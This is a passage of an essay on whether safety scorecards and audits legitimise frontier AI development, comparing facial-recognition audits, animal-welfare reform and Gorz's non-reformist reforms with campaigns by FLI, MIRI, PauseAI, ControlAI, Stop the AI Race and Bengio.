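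He proposed demanding a ban on police use of the unreliable systems and developing ways to fool them, such as glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras. His argument would hold even if audits did not make facial recognition look respectable, because a more accurate system is a more effective tool for surveillance.

But errors also cause harm. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that police could wrongly accuse someone based on a confident misidentification. More accurate software would make that less likely, so whether Black communities were better off with inaccurate software depended on how police would use each version. Hassein's argument is stronger when the worst harm comes from a system working as its owner intends than when it comes from mistakes.

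The auditors came to share much of his concern. *Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, warns that the risks of face surveillance to civil liberties increase as the technology becomes more accurate. Raji and colleagues wrote that audits should not "normalize tasks that are inherently harmful". One example they gave was guessing people's gender, which excludes transgender and non-binary people even when the software performs well on the test. They believed an audit could be grounds for stopping a product but was never enough by itself to justify using it.

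Raji and colleagues were responding to several American bills and accompanying memos that recommended using the results of audits such as *Gender Shades* as conditions for approving facial recognition or for a moratorium. According to them, the wording treated audits as a trusted way to certify that the technology was safe to use. This is better evidence for the legitimation argument than anything in the tobacco case, because legislators drew a conclusion from audits that the auditors rejected. But some of the same proposals would have restricted facial recognition, so the audits also provided arguments for limiting it.

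### Did the audits drive the companies out?

In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling, researching or developing facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft soon said they would not sell it to American police forces, Amazon for a year and Microsoft until there was a federal law. If the audits caused this, they would be an example of graders contributing to a halt.

The timing suggests that the audits were not enough on their own. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years, and the companies had first responded by improving their products and continuing to sell them. The more obvious trigger is the protest movement against police killings of Black people, which was growing fast when the companies made their announcements, according to *Defund Facial Recognition*.

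The protests don't explain everything, since companies went on selling the police many other technologies. The audits had already given campaigners, employees and legislators a well-documented complaint about facial recognition. IBM had also removed facial recognition from its publicly available software in September 2019, nine months before the protests, and Raji and colleagues linked that decision to companies' wariness of audits. They did not consider the removal a clear success, because business customers might still have been using the product while auditors could no longer easily test it. Kairos also restricted access after an audit, by putting its services behind an expensive paywall.

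Most likely, the audits helped make withdrawal possible and the protests made it urgent. The improvements did not end the pressure on the companies. Microsoft had nearly eliminated the gap that *Gender Shades* found, yet it still promised not to sell to the police, which would be unexpected if a strong version of the legitimation argument were correct. But the promise required little change, because Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments anyway. Only IBM promised to give up the technology entirely, and it had made the least progress in closing its gap.

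Facial recognition was a small part of what IBM, Amazon and Microsoft sold, so they could give it up or rule out some sales without losing much business. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their business if they halted frontier AI. Improving a system also has different effects in the two cases, because Hassein feared facial recognition that worked well for its owners, whereas the worst fear about superintelligence is that its owners could not control it. His objection applies more directly to AI that follows orders reliably, which a government could use for surveillance or repression.

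### Kinder farming and complacency

Animal advocates have argued about legitimation for decades, and they also call one side abolitionist. Gary Francione, an American law professor, is that side's best-known theorist. He argues in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) and later work that people should stop using animals altogether and that campaigns for better treatment hinder that.

He argues that because animals are property, the law protects them mainly to the extent that this helps their owners use them efficiently. Producers therefore tend to accept reforms that cost them little, such as handling methods that leave fewer animals injured and less meat spoiled. An animal-protection group then declares a victory and may praise the company, and shoppers learn that there is a decent way to buy the product. A label such as "cage-free" makes this easier because shoppers then ask which eggs to buy instead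 of whether to eat eggs. Meanwhile, campaigners have spent money on negotiating that they could have spent on persuading people to become vegan.

In *Rain Without Thunder*, Francione accepts some partial measures, such as bans that end a particular use of animals outright, provided that they don't replace it with a supposedly more humane one. A ban on keeping hens in cages would fail that test if farmers moved the hens to a barn. His opponents reply that the hens are alive now, and that more space makes a difference to them. They also expect reforms to build momentum, because people who accept that a hen's suffering matters are closer to asking why anyone should keep hens at all.

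Complacency and momentum are both plausible, and a randomised experiment can compare them. In the simplest design, researchers show some people a report of a welfare reform and others an unrelated article, then ask everyone how strongly they oppose animal farming. But a report that a company has stopped using cages also reminds readers that it used them, so researchers also need a third group that reads about the cages but not the reform. They can then separate the effect of the good news from the effect of learning about the problem. A test of AI scorecards would face the same difficulty, because a scorecard can contain both good and bad news about a company.

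Such effects are likely to be small, so the experiments have to be large. Researchers usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the conventional 5% level of significance, a study needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each group

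A study with 200 people in each group would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least 0.28 standard deviations. A small study could therefore miss either effect, so finding no complacency would not refute Francione, and finding no momentum would not refute his opponents. Even a large study would mostly measure what people say soon after reading a single article, but Francione's concern is how years of labels and praise affect a whole society's habits.

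Shoppers also see a label such as "cage-free" when deciding whether to buy eggs, while chatbot users have no reason to see FLI's index. Shoppers can be comfortable with a label because the suffering happens to animals, but readers of an AI scorecard would be among those killed in an AI catastrophe, so they have more reason to notice a failing grade.

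## How abolitionist critics judge particular practices

Holly Elmore refuses to spare any AI company, but others who want to stop frontier development judge companies' policies, tests and promises individually. They try not to suggest that better policies would make frontier development acceptable. Their methods respond to different steps in the argument against scorecards.

### A ranking in which everyone fails

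Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed six of the replies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), leaving out Inflection because it was a late addition to the list. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, added comments.

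Soares wants an indefinite pause on progress towards AI that is smarter than people. He thought that every policy implied "huge and unnecessary risks" and that none was even minimally adequate. But he also thought that some were "importantly better than others", and he ranked them. Gray did the same, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already scored the replies:

| Company | Soares | Gray | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues |
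|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1= | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1= | 2= |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2= |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 2= |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Soares added in a footnote that he would give all of the companies an F, though some would get "a much higher F grade than others". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had given Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Both judgements could be right, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues assessed only whether the companies had done what the government recommended. Anthropic did particularly well on "responsible capability scaling", where it was the only company to have published a policy. Soares denied that anyone could scale frontier systems responsibly at the time, because he thought any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk.

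Soares's disclaimer answers step 2 of the argument, the claim that applying a standard conveys that frontier development is permissible if a company does it well enough. Anyone who reads the post in order learns that every policy is inadequate before reaching the ranking, but someone who saw only the ranking would miss this. His order is close to that of the reviewers who awarded 82%, with Anthropic first, Amazon fifth and Meta last in both. An abolitionist who publishes a ranking therefore needs to put the failing grade in the ranking itself rather than in a footnote, so that people who copy the ranking also copy the grade.

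The order also depended partly on impression. Soares first put Microsoft ahead of DeepMind, then changed his mind when Gray argued that DeepMind's answers were at least as good in all nine areas. DeepMind had mentioned that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, while Microsoft did not mention catastrophes. Gray doubted that written policies gave reviewers much to compare. He asked whether it mattered that one company offered at most $15,000 for reporting a flaw and another offered $20,000. He thought a serious evaluation would have to look at the companies' records.

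Soares considered safety policies much less important than several things that only governments could do. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use, monitor advanced chips, stop the development of better chips, and plan for the moment when tests show that the leading companies can't safely continue. He thought a promise by those companies to stop would not be enough if small research groups were not far behind.

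He also proposed that independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company imposes on everyone else. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether a company may continue at all, or in theory to charge it an insurance premium, payable immediately to the people it endangers. Soares gave no figures, but even a modest risk would produce an enormous premium. Suppose the actuaries put a company's yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people at 1% and valued each life at $1 million. The premium would be:

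0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million = $80 trillion a year

No company could pay that, so a premium based on absolute risk would amount to a ban until the company could show that its risk was thousands of times lower. Setting premiums this way would assess companies individually without favouring the least bad one.

In 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, took the case for a ban to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, being the best of six companies makes no difference to the outcome, though a company that admits the danger may still make it easier to persuade governments to act.

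### A ban as one criterion among 37

FLI also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the leading companies in its index are trying to build. Its October 2025 statement, quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, calls for the ban to last until most scientists agree that companies will develop superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. FLI has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as have the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI.

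David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers, founded Evitable. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Evitable as a partner in a national walkout called for 20 October 2026, alongside a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups. FLI says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. FLI could disclose this campaigning for a halt beside the grades, because readers may reasonably want to know about it, even though it is not a financial interest in any of the companies.

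Endorsement of the superintelligence statement is one of the index's 37 indicators. This partly answers step 1, the claim that a safety grade applies a standard for doing frontier development well, because a company can earn credit for supporting a ban on its own main project. The Future of Life Institute recorded signatures from Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, and from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but from none of those three companies' leaders.

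The indicator has little weight, however. It is one of ten in FLI's information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if all ten counted equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the total, and going from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 points (4.0 ÷ 60). That would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to 2.73, which appears to be a B- under FLI's rounding. Anthropic could then get a higher overall grade than any company has yet had by endorsing a ban, even if it continued building frontier AI.

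Giving the signature more weight would not solve this. If FLI failed every company whose chief executive had not signed, Z.ai would come first with its D-, and the other eight would get an F. But Z.ai is still building frontier models, received an F for existential safety, and has not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signing a statement has almost no consequences for a company until a government is ready to act on it.

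The single indicator therefore shows that FLI doesn't take frontier development for granted, but it isn't enough to make the index abolitionist. FLI could come closer by asking about conduct that is harder to fake, such as whether a company lobbies for a ban or has agreed to let outsiders verify that it has stopped. It could also move the indicator to the existential safety domain, alongside the company's strategy for controlling what it builds. With five equally weighted indicators in that domain, endorsement would still count for only a thirtieth of the total.

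### Holding companies to their own words

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. At the Seoul summit, Google promised to assess its models for severe risks and to be open about how it did so. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. Google called the release experimental and published a report some weeks later. That June, PauseAI's supporters held a mock trial of the company outside its London office. *TIME* reported in August that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same complaint, while Google said it was keeping its commitments.

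Step 1 is weak against this kind of criticism because the critic doesn't have to supply a standard for doing frontier development well. PauseAI asked only whether Google had kept its promise. The complaint also reached politicians who might have ignored a demand to close Google DeepMind, because legislators can object to a broken promise without having a view on superintelligence.

But the method works only on companies that have made promises. Of the four graded companies without a safety framework, critics can accuse Mistral and Z.ai of breaking their word because both had signed the Seoul commitments, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which had not. A company can also avoid the accusation by weakening a promise before it has to keep it, as several did with their pause commitments. Campaigners need a standard of their own to object to that.

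ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* uses Anthropic's words to stop the company from getting credit for something it had not said. In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute's essay *When AI builds itself* led to headlines that Anthropic was urging a global pause. The institute had argued only that the world should be able to slow or pause development if it chose to. Days later, OpenAI published a post that mentioned slowing development "when needed". ControlAI pointed out that neither company had called for a pause and that both were still working towards AI that improves itself.

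According to ControlAI, the companies deliberately express concern to people who worry about AI and enthusiasm to investors, while committing to nothing concrete. ControlAI quoted Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who began his answer to a CNN question about whether the industry should slow down by saying "We're going to keep building it." It also noted that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to regulate AI, and that two years later OpenAI warned that regulation would hurt America's position against China.

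Readers of the essay objected that it left out the rest of Clark's answers. He went on to say that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and that people might one day want to take their foot off the gas. ControlAI also accused him of sidestepping the danger of losing control, but he ended that answer by asking how people could keep control over fleets of AI scientists. The Anthropic essay did make one definite promise, to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

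Another objection was that an option to pause is a clear goal in itself. Someone who expects AI to turn out well with reasonable precautions may want the option to pause and still oppose using it now. Abolitionists could join such people in supporting work on that option, but might drive them away by insisting on an immediate pause. ControlAI would presumably reply that companies can study the option indefinitely while they speed up development.

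ControlAI was right about the claim in its title, and the correction was useful because a company that readers wrongly believe is asking for a pause gets credit for a position it hasn't taken. Its accusation of deliberate deception is less well supported. The quotations could come from a company trying to please everyone, but also from people who are both excited about a technology and frightened of it. Critics who hold companies to their exact words also have to quote them fairly, or the argument becomes about the critics' conduct instead of the company's.

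### One demand for every company

The protest group Stop the AI Race avoids comparing companies by asking all of them for the same thing. In July 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) described how a few hundred people walked from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's. They demanded that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Sloan, a writer, said he would not have joined a march against AI in general, and came because this demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it.

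The demand answers step 4, the claim that grading raises the companies' standing and makes a halt less likely, because it is a direct call for a halt and names no best company that could benefit from the comparison. It also addresses the companies' main excuse, that none of them can risk slowing down alone, because a conditional promise does not require a company to stop while its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that this view was growing among American AI developers, along with the view that progress might soon have to slow.

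Whether such promises would produce a pause depends on what "the same" means. If it means pausing, every company can sign and still wait for the others to pause first. If it means making this commitment, all the companies have to stop once the last one signs. Campaigners who want them all to stop should make the second meaning explicit and name a date.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for employees that avoids this problem. Each signatory would agree to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months once at least N employees from each frontier company had signed. The stoppage depends only on how many employees have signed, which is easy to count.

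Requiring every major company to join also gives each one a veto. If nine companies each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all nine agreed would be about 39%. With only the four leading companies, it would be about 66%. Real companies influence one another, so the true figures could be much higher or lower. A demand that includes fewer companies is easier to meet, but also easier for an excluded company to exploit.

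Several companies have moved towards the protesters' demand without meeting it. The Anthropic Institute wrote that, with systems in place to verify a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Sloan saw the spirit of the demand in this statement, but an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and the necessary systems did not exist. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September 2026 that, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. FLI had observed in July that the earlier proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

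Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, gave the obvious reply to all such offers after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, asked Washington in July for a way to slow development down. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He was right that the companies were free to stop, but a company that stopped alone would leave the others building, and the protesters want all of them to stop. The risk in a conditional demand is that a company can accept it, look responsible and expect never to have to act.

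News reports can also leave out the condition. According to Futurism, nearly 200 people protested at Anthropic in March 2026 and then marched on OpenAI and xAI. The article describes their aim as a complete stop to AI development and doesn't mention any condition. The headlines about Anthropic that June would have given readers a similarly simplified picture of what the company wanted. Making the same demand of all companies prevents unfair comparisons between them, but the demand is no easier to report accurately than a grade.

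Other campaigners treat the chief executives' agreement as a first step towards law. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in London that February. They wanted the companies' leaders to publicly support a pause, which would lead to binding international rules. In November, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) announced a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one to demand a treaty. Those marchers are addressing governments, which could bind companies that refuse to promise anything.

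### Bengio's appeal to employees

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. He addressed the letter, Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He wrote that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He thought the companies' safety work did too little to slow a dangerous race, and he rejected the argument that each company had to win because its rivals would do worse.

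Bengio's advice does not depend on which company is safest, so it is the same for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Westover, by contrast, would steer people who insist on doing capabilities work towards Anthropic. Bengio also appeals directly to one of the audiences in step 3, the employees whose belief in a company's good reputation helps it recruit. If enough of them left, the company would lose their labour and the reassurance that conscientious people work there.

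Bengio said he was not passing judgement on those who stay, and acknowledged that they have more information and resources than outsiders and can use them to do good. The main difficulty with his advice is that the people most likely to follow it are also the most likely to object to a reckless release or cooperate with outside investigators. Bengio quotes a passage by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September over the risk of human extinction, describing colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. This gives some support to Bengio's side, because employees who don't object to anything are not much of a safeguard.

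The effect of leaving also depends on how many people leave each company. If Anthropic is the only company that attracts many safety-minded people, it alone will lose many of them, and its more careless rivals may gain an advantage. A pledge to resign that took effect once enough employees at every company had signed would reduce that danger, but it might never take effect, while a single resignation does so immediately.

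Bengio isn't clearly an abolitionist. He supported the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he is also building AI himself. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes his nonprofit's approach as "not only powerful but also fundamentally safe". His letter asking employees to leave AI companies also recruits for LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. Five days after the letter, Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that Bengio had joined a call for international regulation and for companies to disclose AI security breaches.

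### Reforms that weaken what they reform

Bengio's two requests raise a question socialists have long debated, whether someone who rejects a system should ask for improvements to it. In *Strategy for Labor* (1964), the French philosopher André Gorz distinguished reformist reforms, which are limited to what is practical within the existing system, from non-reformist reforms, which start from what people need and shift power so that they can demand more later.

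Gorz thought the same demand could be reformist or non-reformist, depending on how it was met. A government that promised to build 500,000 homes a year could pay private developers to build them, which would secure the developers' profits, or it could take over the land and build the same number as a public service, which would remove a source of private profit.

American prison abolitionists later made this into a practical test. Critical Resistance, a group that wants to abolish prisons and policing, asks whether a proposed police reform reduces police funding, equipment and reach, and whether it challenges the belief that police make people safer. Body cameras fail, because police departments need more money to buy them and can say afterwards that they have become accountable. Applied to AI, the test is whether a demand leaves frontier development weaker or stronger. Three common requests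 could each go either way:

| Request | Weakens frontier development if | Strengthens it if |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluations | A bad result obliges someone to stop | Companies use the results to win trust and customers |
| Restore pause commitments | A company has to justify continuing | A company may build until it decides that it has reached a threshold |
| Cap training | The cap is low and falls over time | The cap is high and officials treat everything below it as approved |

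Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves, most resemble body cameras. They cost money, they can reassure customers, and a company can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. A test that shows how well a model finds security flaws may even help sell the model. Soares nevertheless called evaluations "at least harmless" and thought their main value was that they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. That is a non-reformist reason to ask for evaluations, but it depends on someone acting on the results.

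In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer automatically pause some of its research and development whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be notified and pause related work too. Publishing evaluations under this scheme would weaken frontier development for as long as the pause lasted. Developers would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds, so the scheme could still make the industry look well managed. An abolitionist might accept it anyway if the thresholds required what a ban would require.

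FLI asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments. Such commitments do more than publishing tests, because they establish that stopping is sometimes right. In 2023 Soares welcomed conditions for pausing as a first step towards not advancing at all, but he objected that companies treated building as normal and stopping as the exception, which he called a "recipe for disaster". He would have preferred them to promise not to scale up "unless we really need to", and to name the evidence that would show the need. Restoring the old commitments would still leave building as the default, so an abolitionist should ask for Soares's version and take FLI's as a partial gain.

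A cap on the computing power used to train a model restricts frontier development most directly, but only if it is lower than what companies would otherwise use. If it were ten times the largest training run so far, companies could go on building for some time with official permission. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two thirds each year, then after two years a training run under a fixed cap could achieve what would have needed nine times as much at the start. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year.

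Even a loose cap could be non-reformist in Gorz's sense, because to enforce it governments would have to find out who owns advanced chips and what they do with them, which they would also need to know to enforce a ban. Soares regarded the ability to know who is building AI as the key infrastructure for dealing with larger dangers later. A government that has built this ability can lower the cap in an emergency, but promises and test results alone give it no means of stopping anyone.

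Soares also considered a strict-sounding rule in which regulators would require companies to show that they understand how a model works before they build a larger one. He thought the rule was probably not worth having if it interfered at all with halting progress completely and for a long time. A reformist could reasonably support it because it makes each new model safer. Even if the two agreed on how much safer, they would disagree about the rule because Soares would also consider how it affected the chance of a halt.
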